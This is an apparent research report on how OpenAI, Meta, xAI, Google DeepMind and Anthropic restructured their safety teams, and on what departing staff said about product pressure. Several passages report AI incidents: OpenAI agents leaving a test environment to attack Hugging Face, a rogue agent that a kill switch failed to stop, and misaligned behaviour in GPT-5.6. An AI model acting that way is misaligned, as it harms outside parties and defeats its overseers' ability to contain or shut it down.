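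These are two different arguments. The memo's is about coordination. Every release needs tests, safeguards and a system card, so more frequent releases mean more handoffs between departments. Putting the work under a single manager can reduce the delays. This is plausible, and the executive in charge of research was unusually direct in stating that the pace of releases was straining safety work. But OpenAI sets that pace. It could also have eased the strain with more safety staff or fewer releases, and the passages that Wired published mention neither.

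In a statement to Wired, Chen claimed that safety researchers can affect how OpenAI trains a model if they take part from the start of a project, whereas a team that only tests the finished product can do little more than object. Outsiders could check this if OpenAI described a training decision that safety staff had changed, but Chen gave no example. Critics cited by The Next Web replied that a safety team inside research is less independent than one that reports separately, and has less leverage to delay or block a product.

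Wired did not report Heidecke's reasons for leaving. He may have left because the reorganization put a new executive above his post, or he may have decided earlier and the company planned around it. The newsletter aidatumpoint said in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that he would stay until the end of July and that Glaese reports to Chen. If that is right, Jain reported to Glaese, who reported to Chen, and both Glaese and Chen were also responsible for research.

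One item on the checklist is whether the manager who judges the safety work is also responsible for a launch date. After July 2026, this was at least partly true at OpenAI. OpenAI did not put its safety teams under the product organization, which Greg Brockman was running, whereas Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team into product groups. But Chen argued that safety should be closer to launch decisions, and his department trains the models that OpenAI launches. Glaese now had to divide staff and attention between alignment research, much of which has no deadline, and the tests and safeguards for the next release, which always have deadlines.

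In the same week, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, its most capable model for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks by itself. The company said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier ones. Under the previous structure, then, staff had looked for, found and reported such behaviour, but this did not stop the release. Releasing the model may have been sensible, depending on how serious the behaviour was. The decision is not evidence about the merger, because OpenAI made it before the new arrangement had much time to take effect.

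Other safety staff left at about the same time. Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, also left after less than a year. In August, Axios cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization", so the changes continued after the July merger and affected alignment research as well as release testing.

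OpenAI reorganized other parts of the company too. The Financial Times counted almost six reorganizations in 2026, according to a Chinese summary of its story, 凤凰网科技's *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026). The chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer, and the leaders of projects in video and AI for science also left. OpenAI responded that it operates at an unusual pace and isn't afraid to change its structure. One person told Axios that the executive departures were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. This makes it less likely that OpenAI singled out its safety groups. It also means the safety groups changed managers while many of the executives they dealt with were changing.

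### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, citing several people familiar with the matter. According to O'Brien's summary of the report for The Verge, Scandinaro would now focus on the implications of self-improving AI.

OpenAI gave an identically worded denial to The Next Web and the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, which published it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The denial included a list of research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement. The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing the first version of its article but had not.

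In both accounts, OpenAI still does preparedness work and has given different subjects to different senior people. Neither mentions layoffs. The Cypriot newspaper Politis stressed in *Αναταράξεις στην OpenAI ενόψει της ιστορικής εισόδου στο χρηματιστήριο* that, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had redistributed the team's duties rather than abolished them. Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development" and that the company's technical progress called for "more robust" safeguards, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

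The Financial Times placed the subject leads in existing teams, while OpenAI said that they all report to Jain. These accounts agree if those teams are part of Jain's organization. If some of the teams belong to other departments, their leads either have two managers or have left the teams that the newspaper described. OpenAI has not published an organization chart that shows which is the case.

It is unclear whether Preparedness is still a team with its own head and members. OpenAI said in its denial that the team exists but didn't name a head. Jain can't be its head in the old sense, because she runs all of safety systems. Scandinaro, who had led the team since he joined, now works on self-improvement, so he is probably one of the three subject leads. The denial was an obvious place to name a new head if there was one, so the omission supports the Financial Times's report. It isn't conclusive,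 because OpenAI also described the work as distributed in April 2025 and later appointed a head.

The Financial Times's description fits the known facts better if "team" has its ordinary meaning of a group with a leader and a common task. OpenAI's denial holds in a looser sense, where a team is people who work on related subjects and share a senior manager. OpenAI could show that the newspaper was wrong by naming a current head of Preparedness or saying how many people worked for the team before and after July.

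Some of the evidence about how the reorganization affected the work favours OpenAI. The three subjects in its statement are the same three that the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework tracks most closely, so someone is responsible for each of the main categories. Specialists may also work better in groups divided by subject, since a biologist and a computer security expert need different tests, colleagues and outside advisers. Testing also continued. In August, after the Financial Times says the team ended, OpenAI published preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the framework's "Critical" cyber threshold. Some of that testing probably began under the old structure, but OpenAI still finished the analysis and senior executives acted on it.

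Work that belongs to no single subject is most at risk. The Next Web argued that "no single team now holds the whole picture". Jain may see the whole picture, but she also has to prepare for releases. Some dangers span more than one subject. In July, for example, OpenAI's own agents left a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. That involved both hacking skill and a willingness to act outside the assigned task, and it isn't obvious which of the three leads would study the combination. It is also unclear who now looks for risks that the framework doesn't list yet. No release depends on this exploratory work, and under the old arrangement it would naturally have fallen to the head of the team.

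Wired had reported the merger of safety and research by 10 July, and OpenAI dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July, so the order of events doesn't suggest that the whole reorganization was a reaction to the attack. Several outlets emphasized that the reported disbanding came within weeks of it. The change to Preparedness at the end of the month could have been the next step in an existing plan, but OpenAI hasn't given a specific reason for making it then.

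Brockman gave integration as the reason for the change, which closely matches what Chen had told Wired a month earlier. The Next Web's introduction says that OpenAI calls the change "streamlining" before a stock market listing. That explanation is doubtful because 凤凰网科技, summarizing the same Financial Times story, connected the streamlining to executive departures, not to Preparedness.

OpenAI set up Preparedness before it created Mission Alignment, so CTech was also wrong to describe AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as predecessors of Preparedness. The three teams had different tasks, and the error makes separate losses look like a succession in which each team inherited the previous team's work. OpenAI ended AGI Readiness, a policy team, and Mission Alignment, a mission team, and their work has no publicly known owner. It then rearranged Preparedness, a testing team whose main subjects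 all have publicly known owners.

### October and November 2026

In the following months, news about OpenAI's safety staff mostly concerned individuals and outside assessors, not the structure of its teams. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information and said the dismissals were unrelated to their safety concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the researchers addressed their open letter to the Safety Advisory Group, among others, so the committee still existed after Agarwal's departure and the July changes.

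David Robinson resigned soon afterwards. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* called him the head of OpenAI's safety department, but the company described Jain in August as "our head of safety". In July she was only the interim head of safety systems. OpenAI may have made her post permanent, or its spokesperson may have shortened the title. Robinson may have led a smaller group within safety, and Kommersant's wording alone is not good evidence that Jain had lost her post.

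In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would examine some of its safety work from within the company. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but argued that their access fell short of what Altman had promised. Lama Ahmad, the executive who spoke for the programme, is OpenAI's "frontier assurances lead", according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' copy of an NPR report. Her title suggests that OpenAI now has someone responsible for showing outsiders that its safety claims are sound. The report does not say whether she has a team or how her role relates to those of Jain, Glaese and Chen.

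## How have Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI reorganized their safety groups?

OpenAI gave most of its safety groups a public name, a leader and a mission, so outsiders could notice when one closed. Changes at other labs are often harder to classify. Meta cut staff who reviewed its products for risk, and later parted with a group of security specialists it had just hired. xAI had so few safety staff that a few departures could empty the team without any formal decision. Google and Anthropic have announced moves and mergers that put some safety groups closer to model development and others further from it.

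### Meta's cuts of October 2025

Meta dispersed its Responsible AI team in 2023, after an earlier restructuring left it a "shell of a team", according to Business Insider reporting cited in ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well*. In 2025 the company divided its main AI organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, into four teams. According to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*, TBD Lab, under chief AI officer Alexandr Wang, would oversee the company's large language models, and FAIR, Meta's decade-old research lab, would continue long-term projects and basic science. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, would lead a team that built models and research into products, and a fourth team would handle infrastructure.

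None of the four had safety as its main task, but some people inside them worked on it. In an undated job advertisement, Meta sought researchers for a Safety Alignment team within Superintelligence Labs. They would develop safety training methods, build tools for testing and monitoring, and adjust language models to follow Meta's safety policies, much of which is launch work. The advertisement is evidence that the team exists, but not of how large it is or whether its manager is also responsible for meeting a release date.

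In October 2025 Meta made two rounds of cuts in one week. Wang announced the larger one, of roughly 600 positions out of several thousand in Superintelligence Labs, according to Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025). That round affected FAIR, product-related AI and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, which was still hiring. Wang wrote that a smaller organization would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. Meta expected most of the affected employees to find other jobs at the company.

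Axios named no safety group among the teams Meta targeted for cuts. Most of the cuts fell on FAIR, according to SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs*, which relayed a New York Times report. FAIR did Meta's long-term research, so exploratory work probably lost more people than product work. It is unclear how much of the lost research concerned safety, so the 600 job cuts are poor evidence that Meta reduced its safety staff.

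The smaller round of layoffs was in Meta's risk organization. Shibu's *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (2025) noted that the company did not say how many jobs it was cutting. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which also relayed New York Times reporting, put the number at more than 100. Most of the affected employees reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* listed the affected groups as product risk program managers, shared services and a team called GSP, which Meta merged into a renamed group, Regulatory Compliance Programs.

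These reviewers worked on product safety across Meta, and these outlets did not describe testing AI models for dangerous capabilities as part of their job. Part of their job was to catch changes that might violate a 2019 order, issued with a $5 billion fine by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Their case is relevant because Meta used an automated process to replace people who checked products before release.

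Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told staff that the company was replacing "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent process that gave more accurate and reliable results. In the new process, software reviews low-risk product updates, and people audit those reviews later. People still review products with high or novel risks.

The plan was at least several months old, since NPR had reported in May 2025 that Meta intended to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Former employees disagreed about whether this was wise, according to the copy of the story published by the public radio station WYSU (2025). One thought that a company has to use more AI to get both speed and quality, provided that people check it. Another called the change almost "self-defeating", because outsiders who scrutinized Meta's new products regularly found problems that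 the company should have taken more seriously.

Measured against the checklist, Meta kept its mandate for risk review but has fewer people doing it. It is harder to judge how the changes affected reviewers' power to delay a release. The Week mentioned reports that executives had grown frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. If those reports are right, the team had some practical power over release dates, whatever the formal rules were. Reviewers keep that power over products that Meta classes as high-risk or novel, but a product it wrongly classes as low-risk may reach users before any person has examined it.

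### Meta hires Virtue AI's staff and lets them go

Eight months later, Meta hired safety specialists from the security startup Virtue AI, including founders Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Virtue AI made tools that automatically search AI systems for weaknesses and guardrails that restrict what those systems do while running. According to an internal memo, keeping Meta's products and agents "safe, reliable, and trustworthy is foundational".

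Meta split the group's three founders between two managers. Li and Song were to report to Friedman, whose team built products, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of the research lab FAIR. Meta set up the group this way from the start, whereas OpenAI moved existing safety teams closer to model development.

On 2 October 2026, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta was letting the Virtue AI employees go. Gold put their stay at four months, though Axios had reported the hiring little more than three months earlier. All three founders left, according to People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team*. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, attributed the separation to clashing work styles and told Gold that Superintelligence Labs remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk.

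Stone's explanation is plausible. Founders who have run their own company may dislike working under executives at a much larger one, and Meta had split these founders between two executives. But "work styles" could also mean a disagreement about how thoroughly to test a product, or how much authority security staff should have over it. Neither Gold nor People Matters quoted the founders' own account.

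The episode also differs from disbanding a long-standing team. Meta's earlier safety staff may have continued as before, which would leave the company roughly where it was in early June. The loss would be larger if the newcomers had already taken over work from others. Meta could settle this by naming who is now responsible for the security of its AI agents.

### xAI

The available evidence on xAI concerns the size and standing of its safety team more than any formal reorganization. For most of 2025 the team had two or three people, according to two sources cited in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. Its job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using xAI's technology to build a cyberweapon. OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams.

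The Post also reported that safety staff at X, Musk's social network, repeatedly warned managers that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. In early January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, were generating very large numbers of sexualized images of real people. According to The Independent, the company said it would block such images in countries where they are illegal and was trying to hire more safety experts. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok".

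xAI's attempt to hire suggests that it wanted a larger safety team, but doesn't confirm the figure of two or three. The Independent repeated that figure with the same qualification, that it covered most of 2025, so its report is probably not a separate count.

In February, xAI lost its most senior safety leader when Jimmy Ba, a cofounder who led both research and safety, announced that he was leaving. Nolan (2026) reported his departure in *X-odus* and counted two cofounders and at least six other researchers who had left within a few weeks. Mia Glaese later held a similar double role at OpenAI.

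The day after Ba's announcement, Musk told staff that xAI would have four core areas. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) listed them as the Grok chatbot and voice product, coding, the Imagine video product, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said. Safety was not one of the four areas. It could have continued as a smaller group within one of them or outside them all, but Musk's list did not indicate who would replace Ba as its leader.

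One former xAI employee told The Verge that "Safety is a dead org at xAI" (*What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, 2026). Another told The Verge there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in either the image model or the chatbot, according to Futurism's *Former xAI Staffers Say They Were Burned Out by the Company's Carelessness*. This second person thought Musk was deliberately making the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety measures as a form of censorship.

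Musk gave a different account of the departures. He wrote on X that a restructuring to "improve speed of execution" had required xAI to part with some people, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. His account counters the suggestion that everyone had left in frustration, but it does not cover how many safety staff remained or what authority they had.

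Several outlets carried the "dead org" remark, but they all relied on The Verge's two anonymous sources. Both had recently left xAI and complained that it was only copying its competitors, so they may have been inclined to describe the company harshly. "Zero safety" was an exaggeration if it meant that nobody had done any safety work. Norman Mu, who led safety work in post-training, wrote in his farewell that the safety team had produced xAI's first risk management framework and its first model cards, which are similar to system cards. The former employees may instead have meant that such work no longer influenced what the company released, which would still be a serious charge.

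Mu was one of three safety leads who left around this time. The others were Vincent Stark, the head of product safety, and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. Intelligibberish's blog post *When AI Safety Teams Quit* places all three departures in the weeks before the January scandal and reports that none of the three people gave a reason. Another account places the departures in February, in which case they can't have weakened the team before the images spread.

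Three leads also seem too many for a team of two or three. The Post's sources may have counted only the people working on severe risks, not those who shaped how Grok answered users. Or the team may have grown late in 2025. Either way, the Post's figure doesn't give xAI's total safety staff.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety in developing Grok, and that it fired him in September 2025, before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported on the suit, which he filed in a California state court. Kim now heads an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reported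 in October that a former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, had told a New York City Council hearing about Grok's risks and his dismissal.

If Kim's account is accurate, an employee lost his job before he could bring a safety problem to xAI's leaders. The planned presentation suggests that there was some way to raise concerns with them, at least until then. But a complaint gives only one side of a dispute, and xAI may have dismissed him for a reason unrelated to his concerns.

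These accounts describe xAI's safety team losing its leaders, much as Superalignment lost Sutskever before OpenAI dissolved it. None describes a decision to dissolve xAI's team. xAI could answer the charge by saying who leads safety and how many people work on it.

### Google DeepMind

Google made several changes to its safety and responsibility groups in 2024. In January, Wired reported that the company had split up Responsible Innovation, a team whose main tasks included reviewing projects against Google's published AI principles before release. The team's leader left the team, and most of its members moved to the trust and safety department. Responsible Innovation was part of Google's corporate side, not Google DeepMind, the division that trains its Gemini models.

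The following month Google DeepMind announced an organization called AI Safety and Alignment, led by Anca Dragan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. It combined existing teams with new ones, including a group for artificial general intelligence safety. In April Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind to be closer to where the company built its models. Other responsibility teams would move into trust and safety.

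Pichai's reason was much the same as the one Meta gave for dispersing its Responsible AI team in 2023 and the one OpenAI gave in July 2026. But Google DeepMind also kept a separate team for exploratory work. In August 2024, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Dragan published a summary of their AGI safety and alignment team's work. One part of the team did alignment research, including interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The other tested for dangerous capabilities and maintained the company's Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A different team under Dragan handled safety training for current Gemini models.

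Exploratory research and launch work had separate teams but shared a senior manager, who could protect the research from release deadlines or take people from it when a deadline was close. Shah and his colleagues wrote that their team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in the first part of 2024. Without a starting headcount, these percentages don't show the team's size, but they suggest it was growing while OpenAI was losing many of its safety staff.

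All of these statements date from 2024, and most come from Google. Companies readily announce new teams but rarely say when an old one has shrunk, so the statements can't show whether the groups kept their staff, computing power or influence over the next two years.

### Anthropic

In March 2026 Anthropic merged three research groups into a new unit, the Anthropic Institute. One of them, the Frontier Red Team, tests the limits of what the company's models can do, particularly in areas such as cybersecurity. Another, Societal Impacts, studies how people use AI and how it affects them, and the third does economic research. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, took charge of the institute as head of public benefit.

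Clark's new post dealt with AI's effects on the public, not with training or selling models, so this merger, unlike OpenAI's, did not place staff under a manager with launch deadlines. The institute covers some of the same subjects as OpenAI's former AGI Readiness team, but Anthropic put a founder in a position to argue for the work.

Red-team findings are most useful to the people who decide whether and how to release a model, and a unit concerned with informing the public may have less contact with them. An announcement about structure doesn't establish who receives the red team's results or when, so it can't show whether this happened.

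Anthropic has a separate safeguards group that works to prevent misuse of its models. Mrinank Sharma, who led the safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, but his departure was not in itself a reorganization.

In August 2026 Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, which immediately left it with fewer engineers to build features. Most of the reorganizations at other labs went in the opposite direction, moving safety staff towards products.

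The engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, however, rather than alignment research. Their work prevents intrusions and model theft, keeps the service running, and protects customers' data. Paying customers want all three, so a company could make such a move for commercial reasons as well as for safety. The transfer would count for more on the checklist if the engineers stayed in their new jobs once the immediate problems were fixed.

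### Is OpenAI's record unusual?

Counting disbanded teams is a biased way to compare labs, because a lab has to create a team before it can disband one. OpenAI looks much worse than its rivals by this count. It ended Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment within 21 months, and then rearranged Safety Systems and Preparedness. xAI could not have produced a list like that if its safety team had only two or three members. By the Post's comparison, OpenAI had many times more people on this work than xAI, even after closing two of its teams.

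OpenAI's changes are also better documented. Several people who left the company publicly explained why under their own names, and reporters could check whether it kept its pledge of computing power for Superalignment. At xAI, the three safety leads reportedly gave no reasons for leaving, and the sharpest criticism came from anonymous sources. Most of what outsiders know about Meta's cuts comes from internal memos in which executives justified them.

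Google and Meta also moved safety staff closer to the people who build models, so OpenAI's merger of July 2026 was not unusual in that respect.

OpenAI stands out for repeatedly closing teams that worked on long-term or company-wide questions without naming anyone to take over the whole task. That was true of AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and partly true of Superalignment. The accounts of Meta and xAI describe no team with a comparable mandate, so those companies had fewer such teams to close. Google DeepMind and Anthropic did have such teams, and the changes they announced brought researchers together instead of dispersing them.

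This last comparison favours Google DeepMind and Anthropic partly because former employees and court testimony have revealed things about OpenAI that its announcements left out. A fairer comparison would use the same facts for every lab, starting with how many people worked on exploratory safety research each year and how many of them were still doing it a year after a reorganization.

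## What did departing staff say about product pressure?

The public knows more about OpenAI's safety teams than about its rivals' partly because so many people left OpenAI and publicly explained why. Several said that products or competition had taken priority over safety. They were describing product pressure, which is the influence of release dates, revenue and competition on safety staff, their time or their conclusions. Press coverage often grouped these people with others who left for different reasons. Brundage, for example, mainly wanted to publish more and work independently, and Campbell spoke plainly about commercial priorities only when she testified eighteen months later.

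### Safety behind "shiny products"

Jan Leike made the best-known complaint about product pressure on 17 May 2024, the day OpenAI's Superalignment team formally ended. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported. He said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" until they reached a breaking point.

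Leike had taken part in those disagreements himself, and Kahn's sources later gave the same account, saying that executives routinely refused his team's requests for extra computing power. So there is good evidence that the team lost arguments over resources, but it is Leike's interpretation that it lost them to products. OpenAI also needed chips to train its next research models, and executives may have doubted that the team's projects were worth the computing power. His phrase "safety culture and processes" also covers the testing of current models, which other groups handled and which he would have known less well.

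Ilya Sutskever, who had led the team with Leike, left that week and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". This is weak evidence against Leike's account, because Sutskever had not come back to work after the board crisis of November 2023 and may simply have wanted to part politely. Leike still told the remaining employees that he believed they could bring about the cultural change the company needed.

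Altman and Brockman answered him with their joint post about tight feedback loops and rigorous testing. A company can follow such plans and still give products priority when resources are short.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, estimated that the company's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16, in an interview reported by Goldman (2024) in *Exodus at OpenAI*. He did not think the leavers had coordinated. He described "people sort of individually giving up" and said that those who focused on AGI safety and preparedness were "increasingly marginalized". Goldman connected the departures to OpenAI's shift towards products and listed three recent senior hires: a chief financial officer, a chief product officer and a former Meta executive to run strategic initiatives.

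The estimate is plausible. Goldman named eight researchers who had left, besides Sutskever and Leike. With Kokotajlo, that makes 11, close to the 14 departures his figures imply. But Kokotajlo did not publish a list of the original 30, and the proportion would change if AGI safety work were defined differently.

His explanation for the departures is less certain than the number. By August he had been gone for four months, and he told Goldman that he could not say why every person had resigned. He suspected that his former colleagues shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI but not ready for the consequences. He also said that Altman and Brockman seemed to have been "consolidating power" since the board crisis, but acknowledged that he could not see what went on behind the scenes.

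Kokotajlo was better placed to describe how OpenAI handled research on the risks of AGI. He said there was a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish it, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish. Brundage complained about publishing constraints two months later, but he attributed them to the number of angles from which the company reviewed its output. The departments Kokotajlo named exist to protect the company's reputation and political interests. If he was right, researchers faced pressure over which conclusions they could share, even when no product launch was near.

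Kokotajlo also volunteered that friends of his still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, and that some former members of Superalignment had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. He had little reason to invent this, since it weakens his case.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Goldman the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial. In the statement as Goldman quoted it, the spokesperson did not dispute the headcount.

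Goldman also noted that prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought concerns about AI's threat to humanity were overblown. Someone who shares their view could accept every fact Kokotajlo gave and conclude that OpenAI was sensibly moving staff to more useful work. His facts are about the company's priorities, but whether those priorities were dangerous depends on how close and how hazardous AGI is, which he could not establish just by having worked at OpenAI.

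### Advertising in ChatGPT

In February 2026, Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation from OpenAI in a guest essay for The New York Times, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." Her complaint was about revenue, at a time when the company was considering advertising in ChatGPT. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, Hitzig wrote that users had given the chatbot an unprecedented "archive of human candor", including their medical fears and relationship troubles. In CNN's (2026) summary, she argued that users had confided in it because they thought the program had no ulterior motives.

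She argued that a company that sells advertising earns more when people spend more time with its product, so it has a reason to train the product to hold their attention. In her view, a chatbot can do this by making people feel dependent on it. Because a chatbot also collects so much information about them, an advertising business could create incentives to influence them in ways that, she wrote, "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

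Most of this is a forecast. She was cautious about the present, writing that the erosion of OpenAI's principles for the sake of engagement "may already be underway". Although she knew the company from the inside, in the passages Scripps News quoted she argued from incentives and the history of social media, as an outsider could have. Her argument would be stronger with an example of a change that staff had made to the model to increase its use. Such a change would probably come from post-training, the group that OpenAI's Model Behavior team had reportedly joined five months earlier.

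OpenAI did not respond to Scripps News, which noted that the company had previously said it was exploring sustainable sources of revenue. Hitzig's essay is testimony mainly about how product pressure affects users, rather than how it affects safety researchers. It does not bear on whether OpenAI gave its alignment or testing staff enough time.

### The pace of launches

David Robinson's job was much closer to product launches. In three and a half years he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He was safety transparency lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. That is a narrower post than head of OpenAI's safety department, which is what Kommersant had called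 him. He resigned in October 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

That averages one major report every three and a half months. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" with less care than he thought necessary. He is the most useful of these witnesses on release dates because each of those reports had to be ready for a launch. His account of the pace agrees with Mark Chen's July 2026 memo on shorter release cycles. As a remedy, Chen wanted safety staff to work more closely with the people who build models, while Robinson wanted the company to change how it approached risk.

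Robinson observed the pace of work himself, but his explanation for it is a judgement about other people's attitudes. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he blamed a culture of "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", which he thought came naturally to people who had succeeded through extreme confidence. A colleague who watched the same launches might have blamed competition, or thought they were handled carefully enough.

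Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Real use exposes faults that no one thought to test for, but the method depends on each failure being small enough to recover from. Robinson did not think failures would stay that small, and argued that AI needs safeguards like those in nuclear power and aviation, where engineers plan for several things to fail at once. He wrote that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do far more harm than any single meltdown.

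He pointed to the July attack on Hugging Face and to a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. The Hugging Face attack began in a test environment, so it is better evidence of careless testing at OpenAI than of a premature release. Haste may have caused both, but the attack doesn't show that a launch date was to blame.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was expanding its work with external evaluators and monitoring models in real time to catch problems earlier in training. The company had delayed work, as The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* noted when it compared it with a later delay at Anthropic. This shows that OpenAI sometimes slows down, but it doesn't fully answer Robinson, because a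 pause that follows an incident fits his description of a company that acts once something has gone wrong.

According to Tom's Hardware, Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change but found this nearly impossible because everything moved so fast. He had helped write the company's main safety policy.

### Staying ahead at Anthropic

Zarkesh (2026), who had not worked on a safety team, made the most detailed complaint about competition at Anthropic. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, he wrote that he had joined the company in October 2024 to do reinforcement learning research on models that operate computers, and came to lead an internal research infrastructure team. He quit about three months before he published the letter in late November 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

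Shaya Zarkesh believed that Anthropic selected altruistic staff and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cared deeply about the world. He thought the trouble began with this altruism, and he did not accuse the company of greed. If Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good, then keeping it ahead of them seems altruistic, and compromising on a safety principle to do so becomes easier to justify. He gradually became disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting the company fall behind.

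*Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026) describes the evidence Zarkesh gave in the letter. He wrote that Anthropic at first doubted whether it should do capabilities research at all, then settled for staying near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally became comfortable with pushing towards models that help build their successors. He also cited Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Version 3, from February 2026, removed earlier commitments to pause development under certain conditions.

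Outsiders can check the change of policy. Zarkesh adds his impression, from inside the company, of how it weighed such decisions. He rightly qualifies that impression with "seemed", since a manager of research infrastructure would not have been present for every decision about safety policy.

Some of his opinions also formed after he left. Hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media persuaded him that his earlier view of Altman had been "far too cynical", according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). The conversations strengthened doubts he already had about Anthropic's effect on the world, and they seem to have had more influence on his criticism that the company was too suspicious of its competitors. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, which summarized a Business Insider report,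 reports that he had compared Anthropic's culture to a hive mind while he still worked there, but had not then seen how its distrust could turn potential partners into enemies.

Anthropic declined to comment on the letter, according to Faisal. But the company had defended the underlying reasoning in a June 2026 post about AI systems that build their successors. It said slowing down would be good, but "it could leave everyone less safe" if it allowed the least cautious developers to catch up, as quoted in Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*. Zarkesh replies that such an argument always favours speed as long as a company thinks badly enough of its rivals. Neither side can easily prove its point, because both depend on what the rivals would have done if Anthropic had slowed down.

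In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to make a choice that fitted its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quoted the claim and agreed that it was sometimes true. Amodei had earlier given examples in an exchange with Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's draft AI bill, including strict filters on biological questions, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin cited as counterexamples deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and the abandoned commitments to pause. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that Amodei's choices had been costly but thought that other considerations had forced several of them.

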